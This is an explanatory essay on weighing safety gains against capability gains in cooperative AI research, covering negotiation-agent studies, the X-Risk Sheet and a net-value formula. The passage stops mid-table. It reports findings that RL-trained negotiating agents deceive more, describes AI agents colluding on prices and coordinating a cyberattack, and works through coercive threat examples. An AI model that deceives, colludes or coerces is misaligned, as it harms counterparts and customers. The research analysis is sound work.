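# Assessing capabilities externalities when choosing cooperative AI research projects

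## What a capabilities externality is and why cooperation research raises the question

A capabilities externality is an increase in the general capabilities of AI systems that comes as a side effect of research aimed at safety. AI safety researchers borrowed the term from economics, where an externality is an effect on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. A method that makes a model safer in one respect may also make it better at reasoning or planning, and more capable models bring risks of their own. For example, *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page on an AI safety textbook's website, notes that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers, and that their stronger reasoning may also make them better at deceiving people. Research on cooperation among AI systems soon raises this problem, because the skills that help one party reach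 an agreement with another often also help it gain an advantage over the other.

Suppose a team applies for a grant to train language-model agents to negotiate. The team reasonably argues that people and firms will hand more of their buying, selling and scheduling to such agents, and that agents that bargain badly will miss deals that would have benefited both sides. A reviewer has to judge whether the grant would make the agents safer or only more capable.

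An agent can get better at negotiating without increasing the joint gain from a deal. Suppose a car's seller would accept anything above $4,000 and the buyer would pay up to $6,000. At any price in between, both are better off than with no sale, and their gains add up to $2,000, which economists call the surplus. An agent that learns to push the price from $5,000 to $5,900 gains the seller another $900, but all of it comes from the buyer, so the surplus does not change. Training increases the surplus only if it leads to sales that would otherwise have fallen through or finds terms that suit both sides better.

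*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) illustrates the reviewer's problem. It used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter model to negotiate, rewarding it for good economic outcomes. On test cases kept out of training, the agent extracted more than twice as much surplus as far larger models, including GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. It also held up against hostile opponents and against stronger ones it had not met before. Surplus extraction measures only one side's share, so the result shows that the agent is a stronger bargainer but not whether its counterparts are any better off.

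*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that training agents to bargain better also makes them safer. The study tested models from several providers, and agents fine-tuned by reinforcement learning, in bargaining where one party knew more than the other. Agents that bargained more effectively for themselves also deceived more, although the training did not specifically reward deception. Joint self-play, in which the learning agents bargain with each other, destroyed welfare. On this evidence, the reviewer should expect such training to produce stronger agents, but safer ones only if the proposal adds something beyond it.

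### The terms

General capabilities are a model's abilities across typical tasks, such as reasoning, knowledge and planning, as measured by standard benchmarks. A model gains general capability if training helps it solve more mathematics problems, but not if training only makes its answers more polite. If training also made the negotiating team's model better at mathematics, which nobody had intended, that improvement would be a capabilities externality.

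Differential progress means advancing beneficial capabilities faster than dangerous or general ones. For example, a project might make agents much better at spotting a counterpart's lies but no better at lying. Some safety researchers similarly judge individual projects by their safety-capabilities balance, a comparison of the safety gained with the capability gained.

Cooperative AI is research on helping AI systems, people and institutions reach outcomes that are better for all of them. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) sets out the field's agenda and illustrates it with an example from traffic. A driver waiting for a parking space blocks the cars behind her. She would let them pass, but one of them might take the space, and the other drivers can't credibly promise not to. A device that let them make such a promise would leave everyone better off.

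The parking problem is also a mixed-motive setting, meaning that the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. So is the car sale, where both sides want a deal but disagree about the price. Chess is at one extreme, since whatever helps one player hurts the other, and two people carrying a sofa are near the other. Trust, deception and commitment become problems between these extremes, so cooperation research cannot study only teams that share a goal.

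Reviewers most need to distinguish a system's cooperative capability, what it can do that helps it cooperate, from its cooperative propensity, what it tends to do when it could either cooperate or exploit. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, a call for proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds such research, makes this distinction and favours work that separates desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones. An agent that can work out the lowest price a seller would take has a cooperative capability, because the knowledge helps it find a deal. Whether it then offers a price that suits both sides or pushes the seller down to that minimum depends on its propensity.

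Much of the founding agenda concerns capabilities. Dafoe and colleagues grouped the necessary skills into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. They took agents' basic preferences as given, largely leaving alignment research to align a machine's preferences with its owner's intentions. There were good reasons for this division of labour, but it means that a project can fully meet the field's own goals and still give better tools to an agent that prefers to exploit others.

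### From dangerous technologies to research projects

The idea behind differential progress is older than the worry about AI safety research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it a name, differential technological development, in a 2002 paper on threats to humanity's survival, *Existential Risks*. (Some later accounts date the idea to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*; Nielsen (2024) traces the term correctly to the earlier paper.)

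Bostrom argued that a technology with large commercial potential will probably arrive whatever governments do. An imperfectly enforced ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but not for a self-replicating machine that could wreck the biosphere after one escape. Because governments and funders can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

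In his 2002 argument, Bostrom regarded developments that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries make them first. A negotiating skill that helps honest and dishonest agents equally would fall into this category. He also counted superintelligence, an intellect far beyond human level, among the technologies worth having early, because its dangers would have to be faced at some point anyway and it could help reduce other dangers. His argument therefore did not treat faster AI progress as a drawback. An assessor who does so is adding the premise that more time before very capable systems arrive is valuable because safety work can use it.

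Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's remark into a proposal for research funders and regulators. They modeled it on climate policy, where governments had favored the development of low-emission energy. In a forum post about the preprint, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they sorted technologies into four categories. Risk-increasing technologies cause harm or could cause a catastrophe. Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful, defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying it, and substitutes deliver similar benefits with less danger. For example, carbon capture at a coal plant would be a safety technology, and solar power would be a substitute.

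The proposal became more modest in revision. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) offered a "responsible innovation principle". The revised abstract called the approach one lens for generating options that would then need a fuller assessment, and the journal version was retitled *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). In every version, the approach requires that somebody can foresee a technology's effects and that somebody can change its timing. The researchers found that both are sometimes possible.

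They had also considered the name "differential progress" but rejected it because the other term fitted better into the literature on responsible innovation. The Cooperative AI Foundation uses "differential progress" to mean progress on skills that raise social welfare in a wide range of environments, relative to progress on skills that can also be used to cause harm. BlueDot's online course unit *Differential Progress in Cooperative AI* includes the 2022 paper alongside readings on secret collusion among AI agents and on language models' ability to reason about other minds.

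The idea applies less well to research projects than to technologies. Sandberg, one of the paper's co-authors, concludes in the chapter *Differential Technology Development* that the approach works best where a protective technology acts directly on the problem, and less well for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are unpredictable and mixed. A language model's reasoning and planning are highly general-purpose abilities. The four categories also suit things that engineers can build separately, such as seat belts and faster engines. But training a model to find agreements changes the same network it uses for arithmetic and lying, so a single project can be both a safety technology and a risk-increasing one.

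### Two spillovers

A cooperation research project may raise general capabilities, or it may raise dual-use skills, which serve deception, coercion or collusion as well as cooperation. People who worry about the side effects of this research often fail to distinguish between the two.

Self-play, in which a model learns by playing against copies of itself, is an example of training that can improve general capability. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026), a study of small models trained as sellers, cites a paper called *SPIRAL*, whose title states that self-play on zero-sum games "incentivizes reasoning". If bargaining games have the same effect, a team that set out to teach agreement would end up with a model that also reasons better on other tasks. This is uncertain because zero-sum games, in which one player's win is the other's loss, give agents no opportunity to learn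 to cooperate, as Dafoe and colleagues point out. The example is therefore relevant to multi-agent training in general, but applies to training for cooperation only by analogy.

*Used Car Salesbots?* gives an example of dual-use skills, since agents that bargained better also tended to deceive more. This correlation across agents does not prove that learning to bargain caused any one agent to lie, but it is what a reviewer would expect if both drew on the same skill. A test of mathematics or general knowledge would not have revealed it. A system can also gain a great deal of strategic skill while its general capabilities hardly change. The 30-billion-parameter negotiator beat much larger general-purpose models at bargaining, and it need not have caught up with them on other tasks to do so.

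A single project may also produce both spillovers. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained a small model in six negotiation environments, including job interviews, second-hand sales and meeting scheduling. Before training, the model often treated reaching an agreement as valuable in itself, and it frequently accepted a proposed meeting time without comparing it with better ones. After training, it turned down feasible but poor slots. In the job interviews, the share of agreements that gave the worker the preferred workplace rose from 39% to 68–72%. Training also removed a severe tendency to leak information.

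Some of this looks like general capability, since comparing options before accepting one is useful in any task that involves planning. Some of it is clearly dual-use, because an agent that guards information and refuses to concede serves a dishonest client as well as an honest one. But the gains reported here are all in negotiation, so the improvement in general capability is a conjecture until somebody runs the trained model on standard benchmarks.

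The two spillovers call for different checks and remedies. Standard benchmarks can register a rise in general capabilities. A dual-use skill shows up only in tests where an agent could gain by lying, threatening or colluding, and the remedy may be to change the agent's propensity to use the skill or the rules it operates under. *Used Car Salesbots?* recommends careful reward design, honesty constraints enforced by a third party, or explicit training against deception before anyone deploys such negotiators. None of these would address a general gain in reasoning.

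### Three questions

"Does this research have a capabilities externality?" bundles together three questions that need different evidence.

1. Does the target property improve with scale anyway? Scale here means larger models, more training data and more computing power. If bigger models become more cooperative without special effort, ordinary commercial development will deliver the property and the project adds little. The evidence comes from comparing many models and seeing whether those with high general capabilities also do well on cooperation.

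2. Does the project itself raise capability? This is a question about one method, and the natural evidence is a comparison of the same model with and without it. Correlations across models cannot settle it. Cooperation could rise with scale across a hundred models while a particular method for improving it left reasoning untouched, and a property that has nothing to do with scale could still require a training method that makes models more capable.

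3. Would others have done the work? The Cooperative AI Foundation puts this to research areas under the heading of neglectedness: "Is this work likely to be done anyway?" If another laboratory would have produced the same capability gain a few months later, the project is responsible for those few months and not for the whole gain. Here the evidence is historical and rests on what other groups are doing and on what became of similar methods before.

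For the negotiation proposal, these questions have different answers. Scale alone had not produced strong bargaining by April 2026, when a mid-sized model with the right training beat much larger ones. It is unknown whether the training raises general capabilities, but the evidence for a dual-use gain is fairly good. Others are already doing the work. Between April and October 2026, at least four papers, all named above, reported training language models to bargain by reinforcement learning.

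That last answer weakens the case for the grant about as much as the objection to it. If stronger negotiators are coming anyway, the team does little harm or good by building one. The honesty constraints and anti-deception training that *Used Car Salesbots?* calls for may be less likely to be developed anyway, since a developer whose agent profits from deception has less reason to fund them. A proposal to build those would deserve its own answer to each of the three questions, even if it used the same models and bargaining games.

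## The argument for weighing safety gains against capability gains

A reviewer who asks whether a negotiation project makes models more capable is assuming that a capability gain counts against the project. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues for a version of that assumption and proposes ways to act on it. The paper is a guide for machine-learning researchers who want to judge how their work affects existential risk, the risk of events that would permanently curtail humanity's potential.

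They argue that intelligence can help or harm safety. A more intelligent model can avoid failures more easily, but it can also act destructively more easily, and a malicious user can do more with it. Citing Aristotle and Hume, they draw on the old distinction between intellectual and moral virtues. An agent can be knowledgeable, inquisitive, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest, just or kind. They conclude that greater capability has a mixed effect on safety, so a researcher can't count it as a safety improvement. They don't conclude that capabilities are bad, and they expect humanity to need them eventually.

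### Models A, B and C

Suppose a researcher wants to improve an existing model, A, on a safety metric such as how rarely an agent exploits a counterpart's mistake. Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two possible results: model B, which scores higher than A on the safety metric and has the same general capabilities, and model C, which scores higher on the metric and is also more capable in general.

In a made-up example scored out of 100, A gets 50 for safety and 50 for capability, B gets 60 and 50, and C gets 60 and 60. B and C tie on safety, but Hendrycks and Mazeika prefer B because C's extra capability could help or harm in ways the safety metric doesn't measure. They call C's extra 10 points of capability a capabilities externality.

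They also want safety research to improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. Many safety metrics rise as models get better in general. They show this for anomaly detection, the task of flagging unusual inputs. If the metric usually rises by 10 points when capability rises by 10, C is about as safe as the next ordinary model would have been, and the project that produced C has mostly made that model arrive sooner.

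Capability research often improves safety without aiming to. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before learning a particular task, makes models more accurate and more robust. An agent with a better model of the world is more capable and less likely to cause unforeseen side effects. An agent that plans further ahead can reach harder goals and may also be more careful about irreversible steps. Because ordinary progress brings such safety gains, Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to work on the ones it would not bring.

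### Narrowing the safety goal

Pursuing safety goals can also improve capabilities, and Hendrycks and Mazeika give two examples. The first is modelling user preferences. Search engines, advertisers and recommender systems have long learned from users' choices, and developers of language models now train on people's ratings of summaries, answers and code. Some researchers call this learning human values. But users prefer smarter models, so training on their ratings can make the model more intelligent. Similarly, training a negotiating agent on clients' ratings would probably make it a more capable negotiator, because clients like agents that win.

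Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest modelling longer-lasting values instead, such as pleasure, knowledge, friendship and other goods that moral philosophers treat as valuable in themselves. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a forum post that Hendrycks co-wrote, adds that such values should hold up better than task preferences when circumstances change a great deal. It also warns against building better predictive models of the world in order to apply moral theories that judge acts by their consequences. Building such models would bring back the externality that the narrower goal was meant to avoid.

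Their other example is truthfulness, which they split into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is accurate if its answers are correct. It is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so answers it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. It is honest if it reports what it believes. Making a model more accurate makes it more capable in general, so they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty.

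The choice of metric can obscure the difference between safety and capability gains. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* advises against using the Brier score as the main measure of calibration. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. A model that is always 60% sure of its answers and right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. One that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Both models are perfectly calibrated, so the whole improvement comes from accuracy. A team that reported it as a calibration gain would be presenting a capability gain as a safety gain.

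Negotiation can similarly be split into cooperative capability and cooperative propensity. A metric based only on the final price mixes the two, much as the Brier score mixes accuracy and calibration.

### Two measurements and a questionnaire

Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure how much a method claimed to improve safety improves its safety metric, and whether it can be used to increase general capabilities. Researchers can check the latter by testing the method's effect on measures correlated with general capabilities. In 2022 their examples were accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, and reward in Atari video games. A team that trains language models today would use benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

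By measuring changes in both safety and capability, researchers can tell whether they improved the balance between the two. More cautious researchers can check for a stricter result, a safety gain with almost no change in capability. The wording "can be used to" also covers effects beyond the model a team trains. For example, a new training method for bargaining agents might not change the mathematics scores of the team's own model but still help another group that applies the method to mathematics.

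For effects that are hard to measure, the paper has an appendix with a questionnaire called an X-Risk Sheet, which researchers fill in for their own papers. Six of its 15 questions deal with the safety-capabilities balance:

- Question 9 asks how the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities.
- Question 10 asks the researchers to argue against themselves and name a way in which the work hastens general capabilities or existential risks.
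- Question 11 asks whether the work advances tasks that capabilities researchers usually study.
- Question 12 asks whether it helps research towards general goals, with a long list that includes prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and sequential decision making.
- Question 13 asks whether general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predicts the skill, judging by how it varies among people.
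- Question 14 asks whether the safety gain accompanies, or results from, progress in other capabilities or in AI research generally.

Questions 9 and 10 need written answers. The other four are tick-boxes, and a tick is evidence, though not decisive, against the work improving the balance. A team that trains negotiating agents by reinforcement learning would have to tick question 12, because bargaining over several rounds requires planning and sequential decisions.

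Question 8, earlier in the sheet, covers the opposite problem, which is whether the approach strongly trades off against intelligence, other capabilities or economic usefulness. Hendrycks and Mazeika reason that developers under competitive pressure won't adopt a safety method with such tradeoffs unless regulation makes them. The ideal project therefore has little effect on capabilities in either direction.

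They filled in sheets for five papers, none of them on cooperation. One paper introduced a form of adversarial training, which teaches image classifiers to withstand deliberately altered inputs. They ticked question 8 on its sheet because the method lowers accuracy on ordinary images and requires more computation for training. Another paper introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that test whether agents behave morally. In answer to question 10 on its sheet, they acknowledged that the team had modified a widely used software library to make a language model generate text faster, which contributes to capabilities research. They considered this contribution minor because other tools already gave similar speedups. This argument relies on replaceability, the chance that others would soon have produced the same gain anyway.

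All five sheets are favourable to the paper they assess, and Hendrycks and Mazeika co-authored two of those papers. They chose the five as examples of work that reduces risk, so favourable answers are to be expected. But the examples don't show a funder what a failing sheet looks like, and a form that applicants fill in about their own work needs an example of one. The questions are still useful to a reviewer who answers them independently.

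### The entries on cooperative AI

Cooperative AI is one of the research areas Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. They want AI systems and people to be better at escaping poor equilibria, situations that nobody can improve by acting alone, such as when cars are stuck behind a driver waiting for a parking space. They also want agents that do better in positive-sum games, where all the players can gain, but only "subject to capabilities externalities constraints". Their examples of advanced research include reputation systems for artificial agents, and agents that help strangers, return help and care whether others reach their goals.

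*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* rates every area from one to three for importance, neglectedness (how little others work on it) and tractability (how much progress more resources would bring). Cooperative AI gets three for importance, three for neglectedness and one for tractability. These ratings are rough estimates. One reader questioned the neglectedness score, citing a paper that counted nearly 10,000 works on multi-agent reinforcement learning in Google Scholar in 2020 alone. If much of that work counts as cooperation research, others may well produce a new project's results anyway, so the project brings less benefit and less harm. The high neglectedness score is easier to defend for the narrower study of cooperative dispositions.

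The post also briefly analyzes the area's externalities. Some research strategies would make agents better at cooperative games by making them better at games in general. According to the post, externalities will probably be easier to avoid if researchers instead give models an intrinsic disposition to cooperate. By this argument, the skills-first agenda of Dafoe and colleagues is more likely to raise general capabilities than work on dispositions.

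The post describes a second side effect, collusion externalities, which arise when a method for cooperation also helps a few agents conspire against everyone else. It argues that some cooperative traits don't have this problem. Willingness to help strangers, for example, supports cooperation in a large, open group but is of little use to a closed one. Work on honesty should also discourage collusion, since collusion often depends on secrecy and lies, while cooperation often benefits from transparency and truth.

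The criticisms the post lists include that cooperation is too closely linked to collusion to be worth pursuing, and that closer connections between agents let failures spread faster. The post gives no experiments on either point, and its claims about dispositions are arguments about what should happen. Someone would still have to show that training a disposition to help strangers leaves a model's planning and its skill at collusion unchanged.

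### From a ratio to an exchange rate

Hendrycks and Mazeika summarize their advice as improving "a safety-capabilities ratio". They use the phrase loosely and give no formula, and an assessor who tries to calculate the ratio soon has trouble.

One way to measure the balance is to divide a model's safety score by its capability score. In the made-up example, A gets 50/50 = 1, B gets 60/50 = 1.2 and C gets 60/60 = 1. That matches their view that B improves the balance and C does not. But the zero point of a benchmark score is often arbitrary. If the designers had added 100 points to every capability score, A would get 50/150 = 0.33, B 60/150 = 0.4 and C 60/160 = 0.375. C would then look better balanced than A, although the models are the same.

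The assessor could instead divide the safety gain by the capability gain, which removes the problem with the zero point. Model C's ratio is then 10/10 = 1. If the assessor records capability as a fraction instead of a score out of 100, the ratio becomes 10/0.1 = 100. Projects tested on the same benchmarks keep their order when the units change, but the result of a rule such as "fund anything with a ratio above 1" depends on the units. The assessor also can't compare projects that used different benchmarks.

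Model B raises safety by 10 points without changing capability, so its ratio of safety gain to capability gain is 10/0, which is undefined. The ratio therefore can't be used to score the best kind of project. Two methods with opposite effects can also have the same ratio. A method that raises safety by 10 points and lowers capability by 5 has a ratio of −2, and so does a method that lowers safety by 10 points and raises capability by 5.

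Subtraction avoids these problems. Let ΔS be the safety gain and ΔC the capability gain. The net value of a project is

net value = ΔS − λΔC

where λ, the exchange rate, is the number of units of safety gain that an assessor would give up to avoid one unit of capability gain. If λ is 2, one point of capability gain cancels two points of safety gain.

Suppose method X gives +10 safety and +2 capability, and method Y gives +4 safety and no capability. If each point of capability counts as a loss of λ points of safety, X is worth 10 − 2λ and Y is worth 4, so X is better only if λ is below 3.

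| λ | Net value of X | Net value of Y | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | X |
| 1 | 8 | 4 | X |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | Y |
| 6 | −2 | 4 | Y |

When ΔC is positive, a project has positive net value if ΔS/ΔC is greater than λ. For X the ratio is 5, so X is better than doing nothing if λ is below 5, equal to it at 5, and harmful above 5. But X beats Y only if λ is below 3, and an assessor who looked only at X's ratio would miss this second threshold.

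Changing the units no longer changes the decision, as long as λ changes with them. If an assessor who set λ at 2 doubles the capability scale, X's capability gain becomes 4 instead of 2 and λ should become 1, so X is still worth 6.

No experiment on a single project can measure λ, because it depends on how dangerous the assessor thinks faster progress is and how useful extra time would be. Someone who sees faster progress as harmless would set λ at zero, and someone who welcomes it would make λ negative. Bostrom's 2002 argument that superintelligence is worth having early points toward a negative value. Model B beats model C for any positive λ, so Hendrycks and Mazeika's preference doesn't depend on the exact figure. An assessor needs a figure only when choosing between a larger safety gain that comes with some capability gain and a smaller safety gain that comes with none, as with X and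 Y.

Errors in measuring ΔC can also change the choice. If X's true capability gain were 1, X would beat Y for any λ below 6. If it were 4, X would win only for λ below 1.5. Two reviewers could therefore disagree because they value time differently or because they trust different benchmarks, and the formula at least lets them find out which.

The formula has no separate term for dual-use skills, so an assessor of cooperation research has to include them in ΔS. Suppose training adds 10 points to an agent's score for reaching deals that benefit both sides, but more frequent lying subtracts 7, so ΔS is 3. With a capability gain of 2, the project is worth doing only if λ is below 1.5. If the assessor counted only the deals, the threshold would be 5.

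### Three objections and the replies

Hendrycks and Mazeika answer three objections to their view. One, raised by some researchers, is that they need to advance capabilities such as reasoning to study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many important, neglected and tractable safety problems don't require this. They add that advancing capabilities is not neglected, so safety researchers can leave it to the rest of the field and use the results when they arrive.

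Other groups are already developing strong negotiation agents, so a safety team can study deception in such agents without inventing the method for training them. This argument is weaker if those groups keep their strongest models private, or if a safety problem appears only in systems that nobody else is building.

Another objection comes from teams who believe they have the best motives and so should race to build very capable AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that any team could reliably keep a large lead over the whole field. Even if one could, they argue, spending the extra resources on safety research might reduce risk more. They give no estimate for either claim, but a team that wants to race needs to show that its lead would last.

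The last objection is that safety work makes people feel safe and leads companies to release models earlier. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered in 2022 that many companies clearly had no credible safety effort, such as Google Brain, which had no safety research team. They accepted that the field should guard against a false sense of security in the future, and their answer gets weaker as companies build safety teams. In cooperation research, the worry is that a company might release negotiating agents to millions of customers because the agents passed a cooperation benchmark that never gave them a chance to profit by lying.

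### Avoiding externalities or weighing them

The sharpest disagreement is about how strict to be. It came up in early 2023 in the comments on *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the interview, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that capabilities work and alignment work were "almost the same thing", and that progress in one had helped the other.

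One commenter, whom another participant credited with early work on learning from human feedback, disagreed with Altman. The commenter argued that what matters is how safe AI systems are when they reach a given level of capability, and that reaching that level sooner doesn't help because the weaker systems were never going to cause a catastrophe. But the commenter also called it "a bad idea" to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities, because researchers would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

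Another commenter defended the rule, quoting from the series of posts that includes *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*. The commenter argued that work on adversarial robustness, anomaly detection, honesty and transparency mostly has no general capabilities externalities, so researchers lose little by avoiding such externalities.

The critic and the defender disagreed partly about what counts as a capability. The critic pointed out that unreliable models and confident false statements are major obstacles to selling AI products, so better robustness or honesty makes those products more valuable. The defender distinguished commercial value from general capabilities such as reasoning and planning. A safer product may sell better and attract more investment, but the defender thought this effect was very small compared with the effect of working on capabilities directly. A bargaining agent that never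 lies may be worth more to a company that needs its customers' trust without being any better at reasoning, so whether it has a capabilities externality depends on which definition a reviewer uses.

The two also disagreed about how large the effects are. The critic guessed that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and none of them worried about externalities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. The critic thought that adding another 10% of researchers to capabilities work might speed up progress by only about 3%, because adding researchers brings diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on computing power. The critic called this a rough argument that facts about a particular case could overturn. Other participants thought safety researchers had produced some of the field's most valuable ideas, citing learning from human feedback, whose effect on the pace of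 progress is still in dispute.

The critic proposed replacing the ratio with a difference, safety progress minus some rate (λ in the notation used here) times the acceleration of AI timelines. The critic argued that ten units of safety with one of capability are better than one unit of safety with none. Under the proposed measure, this is true for any λ below 9, since 10 − λ is then more than 1. Measuring the acceleration of timelines instead of benchmark gains also accounts for replaceability, because a gain that others would have produced next month barely accelerates them.

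The defender accepted the balance as the right standard but not as the right way for researchers to make decisions. Moral philosophers distinguish what makes an act right from the rule a person should follow in practice. A driver might do better by never drinking before driving than by calculating the risk each evening. The defender thought that uncertainty, motivated reasoning and competition would similarly distort researchers' calculations, and so recommended aiming for minimal externalities. *Pragmatic AI Safety*, the introduction to the series that the defender quoted, gives the related reason that safety research that advances capabilities is "not safely scalable" to a much larger community of researchers.

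*Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research* proposed a systematic study of the question and raised the same worry about bias. Its author suspected that safety researchers might be dismissing the problem because they wanted to continue their own work and saw nobody else worrying. The author suggested that one to four people spend up to two years on the study if an initial look showed they could make progress.

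Suppose a project's true gains are 6 in safety and 4 in capability, and λ, the weight on capability gains, is 2. Its net value is 6 − 8 = −2. If the team optimistically reports gains of 9 and 2, the calculated net value is 9 − 4 = 5, and the project goes ahead. A rule against any noticeable capability gain would have stopped the project even on the team's own figures. But the same rule would reject method X when λ is 1, although X is then worth twice as much as Y.

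The better approach therefore depends on who assesses the project. A funder that can pay an independent group to measure ΔS and ΔC has good reason to weigh them against each other, since the rule would make it reject projects like X. When researchers judge their own work and nobody checks, requiring minimal externalities is the safer default, and a team that wants an exception should have to publish both measurements and the λ it assumes.

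## Differential progress on cooperative skills, in argument and in grant rules

A funder who weighs safety gains against capability gains must decide how to count a skill that helps an agent make both deals and threats. In their 2020 agenda for cooperative AI, Dafoe and colleagues argued that when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains largely cancel out, whereas gains in cooperation add up. If they are right, a funder can support research on dual-use skills as long as many parties will share the results.

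### The cancellation argument

Dafoe and colleagues define coercion as trying to get something from someone through threats or force, and they accept that research on cooperation may make agents better at it. An agent that understands what a counterpart wants also learns where the counterpart is vulnerable. An agent that learns to send messages others believe can use the same ability to lie. The ability to commit makes threats as well as promises credible.

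They still hypothesize that large and broadly distributed gains in cooperative competence tend to make people better off overall. Better cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, and they find it plausible that these benefits will often outweigh the harm to anyone left out. They add that larger cooperative groups seem to have outdone smaller, parasitic or warring ones, from single cells that joined into organisms to tribes that joined into states. They illustrate their remaining argument, the one about cancellation, with chess. If two players both train, both improve, but the balance between them hardly shifts.

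Suppose the agents of two firms divide $100 in proportion to their coercive skill. If they are equally skilled, each firm gets $50, and each still gets $50 if both agents double their skill. If training instead helps the agents find a trade worth $120, each firm gets $60 without taking anything from the other. Dafoe and colleagues add that cooperative skills reinforce each other, because an agent benefits from helping its partners become better cooperators.

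They acknowledge that the argument works best for coercion that only moves wealth from one party to another. For threats that destroy something, they rely on deterrence. They give the example of nuclear weapons, which they think have not led to more destruction because the leaders who have them have become much less aggressive towards each other.

### Where gains in coercion do not cancel

In the example, the split stays even only because both agents improve by the same proportion. Suppose one firm starts with a skill of 20 and the other with 10, so they get about $67 and $33. The first firm has better models and triples its skill to 60, while the second improves only from 10 to 15. The split becomes $80 to $20, so the second firm loses about $13 even though its skill improved. This does not refute the hypothesis, which covers only broadly distributed gains, but a funder who relies on it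 has to ask who will be able to use the results and how well. Anyone can use a published training method, but a large company can run it on a better model than a small shop can.

When both sides get better at bargaining, there can also be less to share. *Used Car Salesbots?*, the study of bargaining with hidden information, found that training agents jointly against each other reduced welfare, which would have stayed the same if their gains had fully cancelled out. The study covers one kind of bargaining, but sellers' and buyers' agents would face it every day.

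Threats cause a different problem when someone carries them out. Suppose two parties with weak threats fall into conflict in 10% of their dealings and lose $5 each time, an average loss of $0.50 per dealing. With much stronger threats they are more careful and fall into conflict only 2% of the time, but each conflict now costs $100. Deterrence has made conflict rarer, but the average loss has risen to $2. The stronger threats would reduce the average loss only if they brought conflict below 0.5% of dealings.

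We can't tell from the nuclear example which side of such a line the world is on. If the chance of nuclear war had been 0.5% in every year from 1945 to 2020, the world would still have had about a 69% chance of avoiding one for all 75 years. A long period without nuclear war is therefore weak evidence that the average loss is small. AI agents may make threats far more often than governments do, so rare failures would show up sooner, though most would do much less harm.

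Collusion is the hardest case for the argument, because the people it harms are not the ones cooperating. Suppose two sellers' agents offer a product that costs $4 to make. There are 100 customers, of whom 60 would pay up to $10 and 40 would pay up to $6. If the sellers compete the price down to $4, everyone buys, and the customers gain 60 × $6 + 40 × $2 = $440. If the agents learn to cooperate by keeping the price at $10, only 60 customers buy. The sellers make $360 and the customers gain nothing, so the total gain to sellers and customers falls by $80 because 40 people go without.

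Dafoe and colleagues foresaw this. They cite research suggesting that pricing software may make collusion between firms more likely even without explicit communication, and note that online reputation systems help criminals trust each other. They leave open when greater cooperative skill does more harm than good. A defender of their hypothesis could answer that the customers' agents would also learn to cooperate and could bargain as a group. But two sellers can coordinate much more easily than 100 strangers, so equal skill wouldn't give the two sides equal power.

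*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists collusion, conflict and miscoordination as the three main ways groups of AI agents can fail. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that large numbers of AI agents had coordinated in a cyberattack. A training method that improves cooperation among agents in general would probably also help agents like those work together.

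### One commitment device, two bargains

In a March 2022 seminar for the foundation, Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin drew a more cautious conclusion than Dafoe and colleagues. They pointed out that skills that help agents do well among other agents can reduce social welfare, even when those skills are central to cooperation. The ability to understand others makes it easier to deceive and manipulate them, and the ability to commit to peaceful agreements also makes coercive commitments possible. They concluded that the foundation should concentrate on skills that reliably improve welfare.

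A small bargaining game shows how closely the two uses of commitment are related. A buyer wants a part that is worth $100,000 to it and nothing to anyone else. The supplier has to spend $40,000 making the part before they agree on a price. The buyer can then offer $10,000, and the supplier will accept because no one else would buy the part. The supplier foresees this and never makes the part, so both get nothing.

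With a commitment device, the buyer can announce a rule and deposit $100,000 with a trusted third party, which gives the money to charity if the buyer breaks the rule. The buyer announces that it will pay $70,000 on delivery. Breaking the promise would save it $60,000 and cost it $100,000, so the supplier believes it and makes the part. Each side gains $30,000.

The same buyer holds one of the supplier's confidential designs. Publishing it would cost the supplier $50,000 in lost business and the buyer $5,000 in legal fees. Without the device, the supplier can ignore a threat to publish, because the buyer would lose money by carrying it out and gain nothing. With the device, the buyer announces that it will pay no more than $10,000 for the part and will publish the design if the supplier refuses to deliver. The supplier now loses $30,000 by giving in and $50,000 by refusing, so it gives in,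 and the buyer gains $90,000.

| Rules announced | Supplier's gain | Buyer's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
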